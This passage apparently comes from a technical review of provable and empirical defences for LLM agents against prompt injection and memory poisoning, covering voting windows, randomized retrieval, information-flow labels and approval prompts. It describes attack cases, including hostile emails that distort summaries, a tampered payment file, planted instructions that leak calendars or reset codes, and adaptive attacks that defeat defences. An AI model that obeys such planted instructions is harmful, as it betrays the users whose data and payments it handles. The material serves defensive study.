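A false observation counts against the limit at every step while it stays in the window. Suppose an agent decides from its last 40 observations, and every tenth observation is false. Only one step in ten adds a false observation, but every full window contains four. If the system divides the window into 15 groups of two or three neighbouring observations, the four false ones always fall into different groups. They can turn an 11–4 vote into 7–8, so a certificate for three corrupted votes no longer applies.

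If one observation in every d is false, a window of W observations holds at most W/d false ones, rounded up. An 11–4 vote over a 40-step window is safe only if the false observations are at least 14 steps apart. A 30-step window would hold at most three false observations at the original spacing.

Smaller groups could help as well. If each of the 40 observations had its own vote and the votes split in roughly the same proportions, the result would be about 29 to 11, which tolerates eight corrupted votes. But a single observation often contains too little information for a sensible answer. Xiang and colleagues found that larger groups generally improved ordinary accuracy and reduced certified accuracy. No grouping can protect a fact that appears in only one observation, such as the key or ball at the start of the grid game. Their method also doesn't yet cover questions whose answers combine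 several passages.

The vote can support a certificate for a whole episode if the margin is large enough at every step. Xiang and colleagues certify single answers, but an operator could chain these certificates from step to step as for a memoryless policy, because each vote already allows for false observations anywhere in the window. The model must always give the same answer to the same input, and chance events in the world must be the same in the runs with and without false observations. Only the winning action can enter the shared context, because one group's reasoning could carry false content to the others. If the margin is too small at some step, the certificate covers only the steps before it.

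Long-term memory makes the count harder to control because entries need not expire. An attacker who keeps adding entries can eventually place one in every group, as Sharma points out. SMSR, Sharma's system, therefore draws groups at random. It retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, answers from five of them, repeats this five times with new draws, and takes the majority verdict. If one entry is false, a draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 0.25. The false entry can win only if at least three of the five draws include it:

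10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, below the limit of 10.4%. The same formula gives a limit of 40% for two false entries, 68% for three and 86% for four. Random draws stop the attacker from choosing the groups, but a few false entries collected over several months would leave almost no guarantee. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also samples subsets of the retrieved texts, by default tests with one of eight texts poisoned (20%, rounded down).

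### Guarantees from sampled episodes

An operator can also run many episodes with planted corruption and count the failures. If n independent episodes all succeed, the true failure rate p is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the value that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. Showing that fewer than one episode in 1,000 fails therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

Repeated runs of the same test should not be counted as independent results. In Garby and colleagues' tests, Randori resisted all 141 runs of the harder attacks with two of the three models, but these were 47 combinations of task and attack, each run three times. Treating each combination as one result gives a 95% interval of 92.4% to 100% for the rate of resistance, so a failure rate of over 7% remains possible. Fei and colleagues saw no completed attack in 40 episodes with their tagged messages.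 Even if all 40 were independent, the formula would give an upper limit of about 7% on the rate of completed attacks, and the proof is better evidence for their method than the episodes. For an agent with long-term memory, a whole series of sessions that share a memory would count as one independent result, because a single false entry can affect all of them.

The formula also assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as the tests, but an adaptive adversary can change that distribution. Suppose one wording in 10,000 defeats the agent. A test of 3,000 random wordings then has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker with a copy of the agent has an even chance of finding one within about 7,000 attempts, and can then use it every time. Dongol cites a study in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences. Testing against an adaptive attacker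 is more informative, but the resulting limit covers only that attacker's method. Sampling is better suited to accidental faults, because simulated episodes can reproduce their rate.

### Objections and replies

Even when noninterference protects the choice of action, an attacker can still cause harm through the action's content. In the Slack example, the summary still goes to the right colleague, but a hostile email can make it empty or misleading. The only two successful attacks in Randori's 1,296 attacked runs were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attack had replaced the file's contents with a different payment.

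A stricter policy could require every part of a protected action to be trusted. Without endorsement, Randori blocks that payment, but it also blocks every honest payment of the same type. Garby and colleagues conclude that information-flow control cannot stop such attacks. A vote might stop some of them if several independent documents stated the account number, but payment instructions usually come from a single document.

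Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, so none of the attacks could come through a field marked as trusted. In a deployed system, there is no list of the fields that attackers will target. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a defence that tracked information flow but treated memory as clean let through 84% of direct attacks. A method that tied each memory's authority to its origin stopped all tested attacks and still completed every legitimate task, which suggests that labels can survive storage if the system is designed to keep them.

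Accidental errors are harder to deal with. A cryptographic tag can prove that the doorway report came from the robot's vision software, but not that there is a doorway. Noninterference offers no protection from the software's mistakes if the operator labels it trusted, and if the operator labels it untrusted, the robot can't use its reports to decide where to go. Comparing isolated observations is more useful, as long as the same fault doesn't affect most of them.

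Many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted content. For example, an agent may have to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues found that in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks, the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads.

FIDES can handle this case by letting the planner see only a yes-or-no answer from the model that reads the email. An attacker can cause an unwanted meeting but can't send the planner new instructions. The protection weakens over a long episode, because 20 such answers allow more than a million possible sequences of decisions.

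Dongol replaces noninterference with a comparison to a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could leak. Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so it meets this standard. An instruction to include a password reset code doesn't, because the reference agent would never send one. Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The theorem assumes that each instruction triggers a single call and that when the model follows an instruction doesn't depend on secrets. It covers leaks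 but not other harmful actions, such as deleting a file.

The system can also ask the user to approve protected actions, but each approval has to cover the exact call. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the approval permits whatever message the agent sends next. A planted instruction makes the agent send private data instead, which uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the real reply. Approving the exact text prevents this. However, an agent that works for hours may need many approvals, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests can wear users down.
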